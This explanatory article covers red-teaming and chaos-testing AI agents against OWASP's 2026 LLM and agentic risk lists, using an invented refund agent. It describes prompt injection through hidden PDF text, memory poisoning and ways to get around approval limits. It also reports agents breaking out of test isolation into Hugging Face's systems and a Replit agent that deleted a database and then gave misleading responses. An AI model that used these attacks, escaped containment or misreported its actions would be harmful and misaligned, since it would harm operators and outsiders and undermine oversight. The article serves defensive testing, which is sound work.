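# Red-teaming AI agents against the OWASP Top 10 risks and chaos-testing their safety controls in production

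## What is tested: agents, their safety controls and the OWASP risk lists

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It takes several steps towards a goal and can change things outside the conversation, for example by editing files, sending messages or paying out money. Organisations that run agents rely on safety controls, which are any mechanisms meant to prevent, detect, stop or undo harmful behaviour by the agent.

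The methods for testing such controls come from two older practices, red-teaming and chaos engineering. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as the adversary. Chaos engineering means deliberately disturbing a running system, in a controlled way, to see how it responds. Security teams can start from the risk lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) when deciding what to test. OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its Top 10 list of web-application risks. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing software, notes that OWASP's publications have no legal force of their own, but that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline.

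### How an agent works

An agent runs as a loop. An ordinary program, often called a harness, puts the developer's instructions, the user's message, descriptions of the available tools and notes saved from earlier sessions into the model's context window, which is all the text the model processes at one time. The model then returns text. If that text is a reply, the harness shows it to the user and the loop ends. If it is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes agents as typically calling a model repeatedly, with the output of earlier calls directing later ones.

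In an invented example that later sections also use, a retailer runs a customer-support agent that can look up orders, read the refund policy, issue refunds and send emails. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. In four successive outputs, the model requests the order record, the refund policy, a £40 refund to the customer's card and an email confirming the refund. The two lookups only read data, but the refund and the email are state-changing actions, meaning tool calls that alter something outside the agent.

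In this invented agent, the harness, not the model, calls the payment system, using a credential that the retailer issued. The credential's permissions limit what a mistaken or manipulated output can do. If they cover refunds on any order, such an output could trigger a refund on any order. Memory can make the effects of an attack last longer. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini in which planted text was still influencing answers weeks later.

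All the text in the context window reaches the model as one stream. A web application can protect its database with parameterised queries, which pass commands and data separately, so a customer's name can never run as a command. Respan explains that language models have no equivalent. The retailer's policy, the customer's complaint and a sentence hidden in an attached PDF all arrive in the same form, and any of them can work as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Security people call it indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result.

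### Where the safety controls sit

Controls can sit at six places around the loop. For each place, the table lists one control in the invented refund agent and what that control depends on.

| Place | Control in the invented refund agent | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A classifier screens messages and attachments for injected instructions | A classifier that responds in time and recognises the attack |
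| Tool call | Code checks that the order belongs to the customer and that the refund does not exceed the price | Correct order data |
| Approval | An employee confirms any refund above £200 | An employee with time to look, and an accurate summary |
| Monitoring | An alert goes off when refunds per hour rise far above normal | Complete and prompt logs |
| Stop | A supervisor, or an automatic trigger, revokes the payment credential | A route to the payment system that does not run through the agent |
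| Undo | Staff restore changed records and recover wrong payments | A record of every action the agent took |

The checks on input and on tool calls are guardrails, controls that inspect inputs, outputs or tool calls while the agent runs and can block them. The tool-call check matters most where money is involved, and OWASP advises keeping it out of the prompt, because a developer instruction such as "never refund more than the price" is only more text in the model's input. According to Respan's summary of the 2026 guidance, ordinary code should instead re-check the request and its arguments at the moment of execution. OWASP's project has since taken over the Agent Control Standard, which covers this kind of runtime enforcement.

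Once a harmful action has passed the guardrails and the approval step, only the controls in the last three rows of the table remain. An override pauses, stops or redirects a running agent. Rollback returns software, settings or data to an earlier known state. It can fix a wrongly edited customer record, but not a refund that the bank has already settled. For the refund, the retailer needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the original, such as recovering the money from the customer.

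Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The organisation should assume that manipulation will sometimes succeed and build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it does. Safety then depends on the controls, and the organisation can only assume they work until someone has tried to defeat or break them.

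### The ten risks for LLM applications

OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications on 3 August 2026. It keeps the ten categories of the 2025 edition but renames one and changes the rank of eight.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text in a message, document, image or tool result redirects the agent, sometimes for many sessions |
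| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data gets out through replies, but also through tool calls and logs |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The agent has more tools, permissions or freedom from approval than its task requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A third-party model, dataset or add-on is not what its supplier claimed |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data plants behaviour that may lie dormant until a trigger appears |
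| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A cheap request, or a loop of retries, sets off expensive model and tool calls |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong but plausible output turns into a wrong action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | An outsider extracts instructions, tool descriptions or policy text and aims later attacks with them |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The similarity search that supplies documents and memories returns poisoned material or another customer's data |
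| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program runs or displays the agent's output without checking it |

Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* has a table that prints the list in a different order, with data poisoning fourth, output handling sixth and unbounded consumption last. The table contradicts the article's own text, which says that output handling fell to tenth place and unbounded consumption rose by four. The order above comes from SC Media, which produced its article in partnership with the OWASP project, and Invicti, Respan and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* give the same order. A supporter's comment in the press release for the new edition from OWASP (2026) also places excessive agency third.

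OWASP labels each risk by rank, so the reshuffle changed which risks some labels refer to. LLM06 was excessive agency in 2025 and is now unbounded consumption. If a finding gives a label without a year, readers can look up the wrong risk.

### How OWASP made the ranking

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project leaders also checked that judgement against recorded incidents. Steve Wilson, the founder of the list, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that they gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and built classifiers to sort them. About 86 per cent of the incidents (6,639) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The leaders reasoned that a single noisy year of data should not overrule hundreds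 of people who attack and defend these systems, but that a wide gap between belief and evidence should be able to move an entry.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this gap to a "defense effect", in which teams defend so heavily against injection that few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

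This may well be right, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would also be low if attackers seldom tried or if public databases rarely captured attacks on a company's own agent. Many of those databases catalogue flaws in named software products. Wilson also said that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, so if defences explain the shortage of recorded cases, they are probably defences outside the model. The design flaw already described is a stronger reason for the first-place ranking. As long as instructions and data share one stream, any document an agent opens could let an attacker in, and several of the other nine risks then become easier to exploit.

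The weights do not fully explain the result either. If OWASP had simply taken a weighted average of ranks, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident record would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind any entry that came third in both. Sensitive information disclosure, where vote and record matched closely, would probably have overtaken prompt injection. The result must therefore depend on more than ranks, presumably on the size of prompt injection's lead among the voters.

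Misinformation shows the reverse gap, and the widest on the list. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it ended up seventh. For agents, the incident record may be the better guide to this risk. The invented refund agent, for example, could misread a policy and refund goods that the policy excludes. No attack is involved, so guardrails against injection would not fire, and a team that tested only against adversaries would miss the failure.

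Testers can use the list as a guide to coverage, with ten kinds of failure to consider before calling a test complete. It gives no probabilities. Three quarters of the ranking is opinion, and the rest is based on 6,639 sorted cases drawn from an unknown number of deployments and attempted attacks. A risk's rank also doesn't show how much it matters for a particular agent. An agent that retrieves nothing by similarity search has little exposure to the ninth risk, while for the invented refund agent the third, excessive agency, could cost more than the other nine together. The list doesn't include test procedures, which OWASP provides in separate manuals.

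### The companion list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. OWASP applies the LLM list to a model that serves as a component inside an application, and the agentic list to a model that acts, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two, and OWASP advises reading both. The agentic risks are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. Some of their names vary between OWASP's own materials, so it is safer to refer to them by identifier.

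- ASI01, agent goal hijack: planted text replaces the agent's task with the attacker's.
- ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses legitimate tools in a harmful way or a harmful sequence.
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse: a credential passes to a task or an agent that should not have it.
- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool, prompt or outside agent that the system loads while running carries malicious content.
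- ASI05, unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code.
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning: false entries in memory steer later sessions.
- ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication: an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents.
- ASI08, cascading failures: one fault or attack spreads through linked agents and grows on the way.
- ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation: a confident but false explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
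- ASI10, rogue agents: a compromised or drifting agent goes on acting against its purpose.

The agentic list partly overlaps with the LLM list. ASI01, for example, largely describes the effects of prompt injection. The agentic list adds harms that only appear over several steps or among several parties. In Sotiropoulos's example of tool misuse, an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then emails a summary, with the affected data, to an outside address. Because every call stays within the agent's permissions, a guardrail that examines calls one at a time could pass the whole sequence.

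The list also covers the person who approves an agent's actions. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09, a finance employee authorises a fraudulent payment because the assistant reported that it had verified the policy requirements, a check that relied on a poisoned memory entry. Many designs use human approval as the last safeguard before an irreversible act. If the approver sees only the agent's own summary, whatever corrupted the agent also affects the approval.

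Other entries don't require an attacker. Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with a monitoring agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, after which other defensive agents accept the alert and shut services down. His example of a rogue agent is one on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database and then produced misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. Imitating an attacker is a poor way to find failures like these, so testers need a method that starts with a malfunction.

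### Red-teaming and chaos engineering

Red-teaming takes its name from American military exercises of the Cold War, in which a "red" force played the Soviet side. By the 1970s the US government was doing something similar with its computer systems, sending "tiger teams" to break into them and find the weaknesses before an enemy did. The basic steps have changed little. The owner authorises the exercise and sets its limits. The team chooses a goal that a real adversary would have, studies the target, attacks it, and records both failed and successful attempts. The owner fixes what the team found, and the team tries again. For the invented refund agent, the goal might be to get money for an order that never existed.

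Chaos engineering began at Netflix around 2010, as the company was moving its service to Amazon's cloud. Servers there could disappear without warning, so Netflix's engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when staff could respond. The shutdowns were frequent enough that teams could not ignore the problem and had to build services that kept working when a server was lost.

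Engineers at Netflix later set out the method in a short public statement, the *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, which turned random breakage into an experiment. The experimenter first defines the steady state, which is the system's measurable normal behaviour. For the invented refund agent, this might be the number of refunds per hour and the share that match the policy. The hypothesis is that the steady state will continue during the disturbance. The experimenter then causes a real-world event, such as a server crash or a lost connection, and looks for differences between the disturbed part of the system and an undisturbed part. The *Principles* also call for a small blast radius, meaning that the test should affect few users, data and systems. They recommend experimenting in production, which is harder to justify when the system can pay out money.

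Fault injection means deliberately causing an error, delay or outage. It becomes a chaos experiment when it has a stated hypothesis, a measured steady state, a limited scope and a condition for aborting.

Some practitioners think that agents need this engineering tradition more than they need further gates. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that nobody can inspect and approve an agent's behaviour beforehand because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He expects agent security to come to resemble site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, in which teams detect and correct failures quickly. He also thinks that cutting back an agent's powers removes its ability to repair itself. That claim is less useful for an agent that handles payments, since a faster repair does not bring back a settled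 refund. His point about inspection is a good reason to test the running system, including its controls, instead of relying on a review of its design.

Red-teaming tests whether an adversary can defeat a control, while fault injection tests whether the control still works when something breaks. In the invented refund agent, for example, an employee must confirm any refund above £200. A red-teamer might claim £600 for a damaged sofa and try to get the agent to pay it as four refunds of £150. An engineer injecting faults would submit an honest £600 claim, switch off the approval service and check whether the payment goes through. If the payment goes ahead unchecked, the control fails open; if the payment stays blocked, the control fails closed. The rule could pass either test and fail the other. A capable attacker may also combine the two methods by flooding the approval service with requests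 until it stops responding, then asking for the money.

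## Turning the risk list into a test plan

An entry on OWASP's list is too broad to test directly, so a tester has to turn it into specific cases. For prompt injection, one case might be to send the agent a particular email and check whether money leaves the account. To write such a case, the tester has to know what the agent can do and which controls should stop it, so the plan starts with a description of the system.

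### The invented support agent

The retailer's support agent, an invented example, receives messages by email. The retailer runs many copies of the agent at once, and together they take 30 state-changing actions a minute, or 43,200 a day. The plan covers five of the controls already described: the input filter, the refund limit (the code that checks the price and who placed the order), the approval queue for refunds above £200, the stop switch on the payment credential, and refund reversal.

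### From a risk to a test

A usable test case names the harm, the control that should prevent it, the point where the attack or fault enters, an observable outcome, the pass criterion and the number of trials. An OWASP entry usually supplies only one or two of these. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, OWASP arranges its ten risks in three concentric rings. The outer ring contains the ways in, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that carry an attack further, such as excessive agency and improper output handling. The centre contains the resulting harms, which are disclosure of data, runaway consumption and misinformation. A test case therefore has to combine entries, for example with prompt injection as the way in and disclosure of data as the harm.

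Here is one complete test case for the invented agent.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Harm | The retailer pays a refund to someone who did not place the order |
| Control | The input filter, with the refund limit behind it |
| Entry point | A PDF attached to a customer's email, with instructions in white text on a white background |
| Observable outcome | A refund for the targeted order in the payment records |
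| Pass criterion | No such refund in any trial, and the filter blocks at most 3 of 300 ordinary emails |
| Trials | 299 attack emails and 300 ordinary ones |

The white text comes from an example in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a page of test procedures. In that example, a support-desk ticket contains invisible text telling the system to fetch the main database password and put it in the answer. The test checks whether the system calls the password tool and then takes any action that sends data outside. The Exchange recommends looking for these downstream effects because they usually reveal more than a scan of the model's output. The invented agent could refuse in its reply and still issue the refund, so testers should read the payment records.

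The test includes ordinary emails because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. These emails measure the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that a control wrongly blocks.

If the filter stops all 299 attack emails, the refund limit behind it never runs and the team learns nothing about that limit. The Exchange advises testers to send attacks through the same interface that customers use, so that every production filter is in the path. It also advises them to send hand-made tool requests straight to the code that checks them, bypassing the model. For the invented agent, this second test means asking the payment gateway directly for a refund on somebody else's order.

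Conventional flaws can matter here too. The refund limit relies on the sender's address, so an attacker who forges that address may get past the ownership check without manipulating the model. The Exchange advises combining AI tests with ordinary security testing for reasons like this.

Before attacking, testers should confirm that each control works under normal conditions. For example, a genuine £250 claim should appear in the approval queue. The Exchange points out that without this baseline, nobody can tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

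### Setting the pass criterion

Under the Exchange's rule, a test fails if the organisation cannot accept the severity of the harm, given how likely someone is to try the attack. Testers should assume that attackers know the published attacks. Likelihood is then high wherever an attacker can write to the system directly. For indirect injection, the Exchange lets testers consider how hard it would be to plant the text unnoticed. This does little to lower the likelihood for the invented agent, because an attacker can plant text in its input with one email.

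The rule also allows a pass when an attack succeeds but triggers an alert that people answer in time. This is lenient for a fast system. An agent that takes 30 actions a minute will take 300 more if a supervisor needs ten minutes to respond, though some of those actions may be harmless.

Because the rule depends on judgement, the team should decide which harms it will accept before it sees any results. It is easy to find a harm tolerable once the agent has caused it. The Exchange has a useful step for this, in which testers remove attacks whose success the organisation would accept, but keep them on file in case it later becomes less tolerant of the risk.

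### Choosing the number of trials

Controls written in ordinary code need few trials. The refund limit should return the same result for the same request every time, so testers only need to try edge cases. They might request a refund for the exact price, one for a penny more, a second partial refund that takes the total above the price, and two refunds at the same time.

Anything that depends on the model needs many trials, since the same email can produce different actions on different runs. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, the team needs

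*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

This gives 29 trials for an attack that works one time in ten, 299 for one time in a hundred and 2,995 for one time in a thousand. The 299 trials in the example would probably reveal a one-in-a-hundred weakness, but have only about a one-in-four chance of revealing a one-in-a-thousand weakness.

Which *p* matters should depend on the harm a failure would cause. If the invented fleet made a mistake in one of every thousand state-changing actions, it would make about 43 mistakes a day. An attacker who can send emails automatically can succeed even if only a small fraction of them work. The Exchange warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes merely because testers seldom saw them.

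The formula assumes independent attempts, and 299 copies of one email test only one wording. The Exchange recommends varying each attack with synonyms, encodings and changes of format. The team can spread its trials over these variants, but *p* then becomes an average that could hide one variant that works almost every time. Conversations need their own trials, because an attack that fails in the first message may succeed by the tenth. A ten-message conversation counts as one trial.

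### The ten risks applied to the agent

The table gives one test for each entry in the 2026 list. Attacking the running agent is a poor way to test two of the risks, so the table marks these with an asterisk and gives a replacement check.

| 2026 risk | Test of the invented agent | Existing control | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Hidden text in an attachment asks for a refund on another customer's order | Input filter, refund limit | The payment records show no such refund |
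| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | A customer asks in several ways for the address on someone else's order, where testers have planted a fictitious one | None designed for this | No outgoing email or log contains the planted address |
| 3. Excessive agency | Testers list everything the agent's credential permits, then use it to request oversized refunds directly | Refund limit, approval queue | The credential permits only what the task needs, and the controls reject or hold every oversized refund |
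| 4. Supply chain* | Testers offer the release process an altered copy of a tool | None | The release process rejects the copy |
| 5. Data and model poisoning* | Testers run a fixed set of past claims with known correct decisions | None | Decisions stay within an agreed margin of the last accepted version |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | One email lists 500 order numbers and asks about each | Stop switch, after the event | Model and tool calls per email stay below a set maximum |
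| 7. Misinformation | Testers submit honest claims, some of which the policy excludes | Approval queue above £200, refund reversal after the event | The share of wrong decisions stays below an agreed limit |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Testers ask for the agent's instructions, which contain a planted marker phrase | None designed for this | No reply contains the phrase or a recognisable paraphrase of the instructions |
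| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | If the agent searches past emails by similarity, testers query the index as one customer for another's emails | None | The index returns nothing |
| 10. Improper output handling | An email leads the agent to include web code in the summary it sends to the approval queue | None | The employee's screen shows the code as plain text |

The third column shows gaps in the retailer's controls before anyone runs an attack. The retailer built its controls around refunds, and only the first, third and seventh risks have a control that can act before the harm. The queue covers the seventh only above £200. Testing only the existing controls would miss these gaps. The Exchange tells testers to set minimum coverage in advance and to report anything left untested as a finding.

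Some tests don't require an adversary. To limit excessive agency, OWASP advises reducing the agent's tools, what those tools can do and their permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Testers can therefore begin the third row by reviewing a list of the agent's tools and permissions. If the payment credential can also change a customer's bank details, they already have a finding.

The ninth row applies only if the retailer adds similarity search, since this agent looks up orders by number. Under the Exchange's criterion, an index that returns another customer's emails fails even if the model does not use them, because the data has already crossed the boundary meant to contain it.

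The tenth row involves the approval queue, where the employee reads the agent's summary in a browser. If the browser runs code from that summary, an attacker could reach the account that approves payments.

### Supply chain and poisoning

Attacks on a running agent show how its installed components respond to the inputs testers chose. Testers who do not know a poisoned model's trigger are unlikely to find it by chance. A compromised software library may do damage without any connection to the conversation.

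For the supply chain, the retailer can start by listing the components of its AI system in an AI bill of materials, for which OWASP (2026) offers an open-source generator. The retailer can check each installed file against a signature or checksum from its supplier, and then test that check by submitting an altered file, as in the fourth row. These checks can confirm that a component is the one its supplier released, but not that the supplier's version was clean.

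For poisoning, the Exchange relies on model performance validation, running the model on test cases with known correct outputs and looking for lasting changes in behaviour. In the invented case, this would expose a new version that suddenly approved excluded claims. Like a runtime attack, though, the method misses a dormant trigger unless one of the test cases contains it. A retailer that rents its model also cannot inspect the training data, so it depends on the supplier's assurances and the limits around the agent.

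Runtime tests do cover one part of the poisoning problem. The Exchange suggests editing the documents an agent consults, using only the access a real attacker would have, and checking whether the agent's answers change. If suppliers or temporary staff can edit the retailer's refund policy, testers can change a sentence in a test copy and see what the agent then refunds.

### Choosing a procedure

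Teams can combine three published procedures, each suited to a different part of the process.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) is the most complete guide to organising an engagement from start to finish. It has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the phases when the draft opened for public comment in July. During reconnaissance, for example, testers may infer which model family a system uses from how it refuses requests. In the persistence phase, they check whether a compromise outlasts the conversation, perhaps through the agent's memory. During remediation, the team pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it in future.

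OWASP's site dates Version 1.0 of the manual to 20 October 2026, and the phases in that version match those in the July draft. Because NeuralTrust had already called the draft v1.0, a plan that follows the manual should record the date as well as the version number. The manual's title is also easy to confuse with that of the Gen AI Red Teaming Guide, a separate document that OWASP (2025) announced in January 2025.

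The AI Exchange page is better for writing and running a single test. Its procedure for prompt injection has nine steps. Testers

1. collect known attacks,
2. adapt them to the system,
3. pair each one with a way of detecting success,
4. send some through documents and tool results,
5. vary the wording,
6. run the set several times,
7. judge the severity of each success,
8. decide whether the system passes, and
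9. repeat the test as attacks and circumstances change.

The second step takes the most thought. A stock attack that makes a chatbot swear would tell the retailer little about its refunds.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025), released on 28 May 2025, is the best source of ideas for attacks on agents, and the Exchange recommends it as the main method for adversarial exercises. It sets out twelve categories of threat with test requirements, practical steps and, in some cases, sample prompts. In one permissions test, testers give the agent a task that needs temporary extra powers, try to use those powers for something else, and check afterwards that the powers have been removed. For the invented agent, this could mean waiting for an employee to approve a £600 refund, then immediately requesting another to see whether the approval carries over. The guide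 also covers human checkers who cannot be reached and physical machinery, though the retailer can skip the machinery tests.

Huang leaves out threat modelling, risk ranking and detailed fixes, and warns that some of the test methods are emerging practices rather than established standards. A team that used only this guide could end up with a long list of weaknesses and no way to decide which ones matter. The Exchange gives four factors for ranking them: how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it spreads to other agents, and whether the damage is irreversible. By these factors, a refund that had already settled would rank above a rude reply, even if the rude reply were far easier to provoke.

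An online summary of the alliance's guide, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists measures that a plan can adopt as observable outcomes: the time taken to detect and block unauthorised access, the share of attempts that succeed, the time to containment and the number of malicious actions that went undetected. Testers can count undetected actions only if they keep their own record of everything they did, so the plan should require one.

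### Naming the edition

Every risk label in the plan should include the year of its list, because LLM06 now refers to unbounded consumption instead of excessive agency. Suppose the invented retailer wrote "LLM06, test monthly" in its plan in the spring of 2026, and a new tester took over in the autumn. Using the current list, the tester would make many model calls and check the bill. Nobody would check what the payment credential allows, but the monthly report would still show LLM06 as covered.

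Matching risks by name only partly solves the problem, because some entries now cover more than they did. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that prompt injection now includes attacks hidden in images or audio. Poisoning now includes subversion of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. A set of text-only attacks from 2025 would leave part of the 2026 prompt injection entry untested. This gap matters for the invented agent because its customers send photographs of broken kettles.

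OWASP's website made it easy to pick the wrong edition. Eric (2026) reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a blog post on a Taiwanese technology site, that the list's landing page still showed the 2025 risks on 5 and 12 August, with a statement that no newer version existed. By then the 2026 edition was already available on another page of the site.

The edition year also matters when a team links its tests to other standards. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 security, governance and compliance frameworks. A team can use it to describe a control in terms its auditors know, but if it looks up a label from the wrong edition, it will find the wrong controls.

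### Rules of engagement and skills

Rules of engagement set out in writing what the testers may do. For the invented agent, they should name the person who authorises the test, the accounts and orders testers may use, the attacks testers must not try, and the people who can stop the test. They should also cover what happens if a tester finds a real customer's data. The retailer can only authorise attacks on its own systems, so it may need separate permission from its payment provider, its email host and the supplier of its model.

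The Exchange treats human oversight as a target for false urgency, confusing requests or sheer volume. To test the employees who approve refunds, a tester might submit fifty harmless refund requests for £210 and then a fraudulent one for £600. Employees who know about the test will look harder than usual, which makes the result too favourable. If the retailer decides not to tell them, the rules should name the manager who agreed to this and forbid using the results against individuals.

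The Exchange says that teams need expertise in machine learning and offensive security, plus search engineering if the system retrieves documents. Huang writes for experienced security professionals who already understand program interfaces, permissions and network protocols. The guide also calls skill in social engineering (manipulating people into breaking rules) valuable, because getting a model past its guardrails takes similar skills. The invented retailer should add someone from its refunds department, because testing for misinformation depends on knowing which claims the policy excludes, and a security specialist may not notice that a plausible refund was wrong.

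A company without these skills can hire a supplier, but it needs to choose carefully. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) describes OWASP's criteria for judging suppliers. Good suppliers run reproducible tests over several turns, design attacks for the specific system and have people verify serious findings. Warning signs include stock collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) presented as original work, and promises of complete coverage. A supplier that examines only the model's text output, without testing tool calls, would miss most of what could go wrong with the refund agent.

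### When to test again

The Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. A result therefore applies to that combination, and a change to any part of it should trigger a retest. Repeating every test after each change would be slow, so the plan can list in advance the tests that each kind of change affects most.

| Change to the invented agent | Tests to repeat first |
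|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every test that depends on the model, including the ordinary emails |
| New wording in the developer's instructions | Prompt injection, hidden context exposure and misinformation |
| New tool or source of documents | A fresh search for entry points, then prompt injection through each new one |
| Wider permissions, or an approval threshold above £200 | Direct requests to the payment gateway, and the approval queue |
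| New version of the input filter | Attacks on the filter and its false-positive rate |

A small change to the agent can introduce new risks. If the retailer let the agent search past emails so that it could write friendlier replies, the ninth risk would apply for the first time, and any customer could plant text for the agent to find later. A supplier may also update a rented model without changing its name. The retailer can ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one, or run a small set of tests every day and investigate if the results change.

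Some retests should run on a schedule, because attacks improve even when the agent stays the same. The Exchange calls for regular runs, including at least one before deployment, and Huang recommends continuous testing before and after release. According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP manual describes turning successful attacks into regression tests, which run automatically whenever developers change the software. These tests should include new variants of each attack. Otherwise, a fix that blocks only the original wording would pass, and an attacker could get around it by rephrasing the email.

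## Containing the test so that it does no harm

If an attack works, the agent does something harmful, such as paying a refund to a stranger. Before running the attack, the team has to decide whether the refund will be real, who could lose money, and how to stop the test if it goes further than intended.

### Choosing the environment

The invented retailer can test its support agent in five settings, which the table lists roughly from the most sheltered to the most exposed.

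| Environment | What it can reveal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy, with a fake payment system and no route to the outside | Whether attacks get past the guardrails and whether the code checks hold | The isolation has a gap, or the fake payment system accepts requests that the real one would reject |
| Staging, the shared system where developers try out new releases | Whether the parts work together and whether alerts reach the right people | Someone has left a live credential or a real customer's address in it |
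| Recorded traffic, in which a copy receives past customer emails | How the agent and the input filter handle the variety of real messages | Private data leaks, or the copy writes to the customers again |
| A small share of live traffic | How the agent behaves with current customers and real suppliers | A few customers lose money or get wrong answers |
| Full production | Problems that appear only at full scale, such as an overloaded approval queue | The test can harm any customer |

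Recorded traffic works best for single messages, because the recorded replies don't change in response to what the copy says. If the copy asks a customer for a photograph and the original agent did not, the customer's next recorded email no longer fits the conversation. Replay is therefore useful for measuring how many ordinary emails the input filter wrongly blocks, but it is a poor way to test a ten-message exchange.

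Attacks on a copy should also pass through every filter used in production, and the OWASP AI Exchange suggests that testers may need a dedicated interface for this. The retailer's testers, for example, could email the PDF to the copy's own inbox instead of pasting its contents into the prompt.

Testing on more of the live traffic is faster but puts more people at risk. A test on 1 per cent of the retailer's traffic covers about 432 state-changing actions a day, so the 2,995 trials needed to look for a one-in-a-thousand fault would take about seven days. On full traffic they would take 100 minutes, but the fault could then affect anyone.

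### Whether to test in production

The *Principles of Chaos Engineering* favour testing in production because systems behave differently depending on their environment and traffic, so only real traffic reliably shows how requests travel through them. A test copy of the system also goes out of date when somebody changes the live system without updating the copy. The *Principles* acknowledge that even a small experiment may cause customers some short-term trouble.

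Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives more cautious advice for agents. Its *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* tells teams to run fault experiments at least monthly, outside production, where the system is "safe to break". It also recommends game days, in which the operations team deliberately causes failures in a production-like environment and practises its response. Before each experiment, the team should write down which fallback should take over, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery should take.

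The disagreement is partly about how much harm a failure does. When Netflix lost a server, a viewer might have had to restart a film, which matters less than a wrongly paid refund.

Testing a copy of an agent could give a badly misleading failure rate, even if the copy differs from the live agent only in its instructions and harness. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, the rate at which a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and instructions of a commercial product instead of the lighter instructions used in research.

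The retailer can avoid that error by loading the live agent's instructions, tools and model version into the copy. It cannot copy its payment provider, the habits of its refunds staff or the load of a busy Monday morning, so it can test their effects only on the live system. It makes sense to run every attack and fault in the copy first, fix what fails, and then run in production only the experiments that the team expects the controls to pass. Even in production, testers can avoid involving real customers by sending attacks through the live agent from accounts that the retailer owns.

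### When tests reached real systems in 2026

Testing on an isolated copy is safe only if the isolation holds. In 2026 several organisations discovered that agents under test had broken into, or tried to interfere with, outsiders' systems. These were tests of hacking skill, often with the models' usual safeguards switched off, so a breakout was much more likely than it would be with a refund agent. But some of the mistakes that let the agents out could happen in any test environment.

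In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had relied on this service to provide controlled access without letting the agents out, but they found a way through it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that roughly 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had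 joined the attack.

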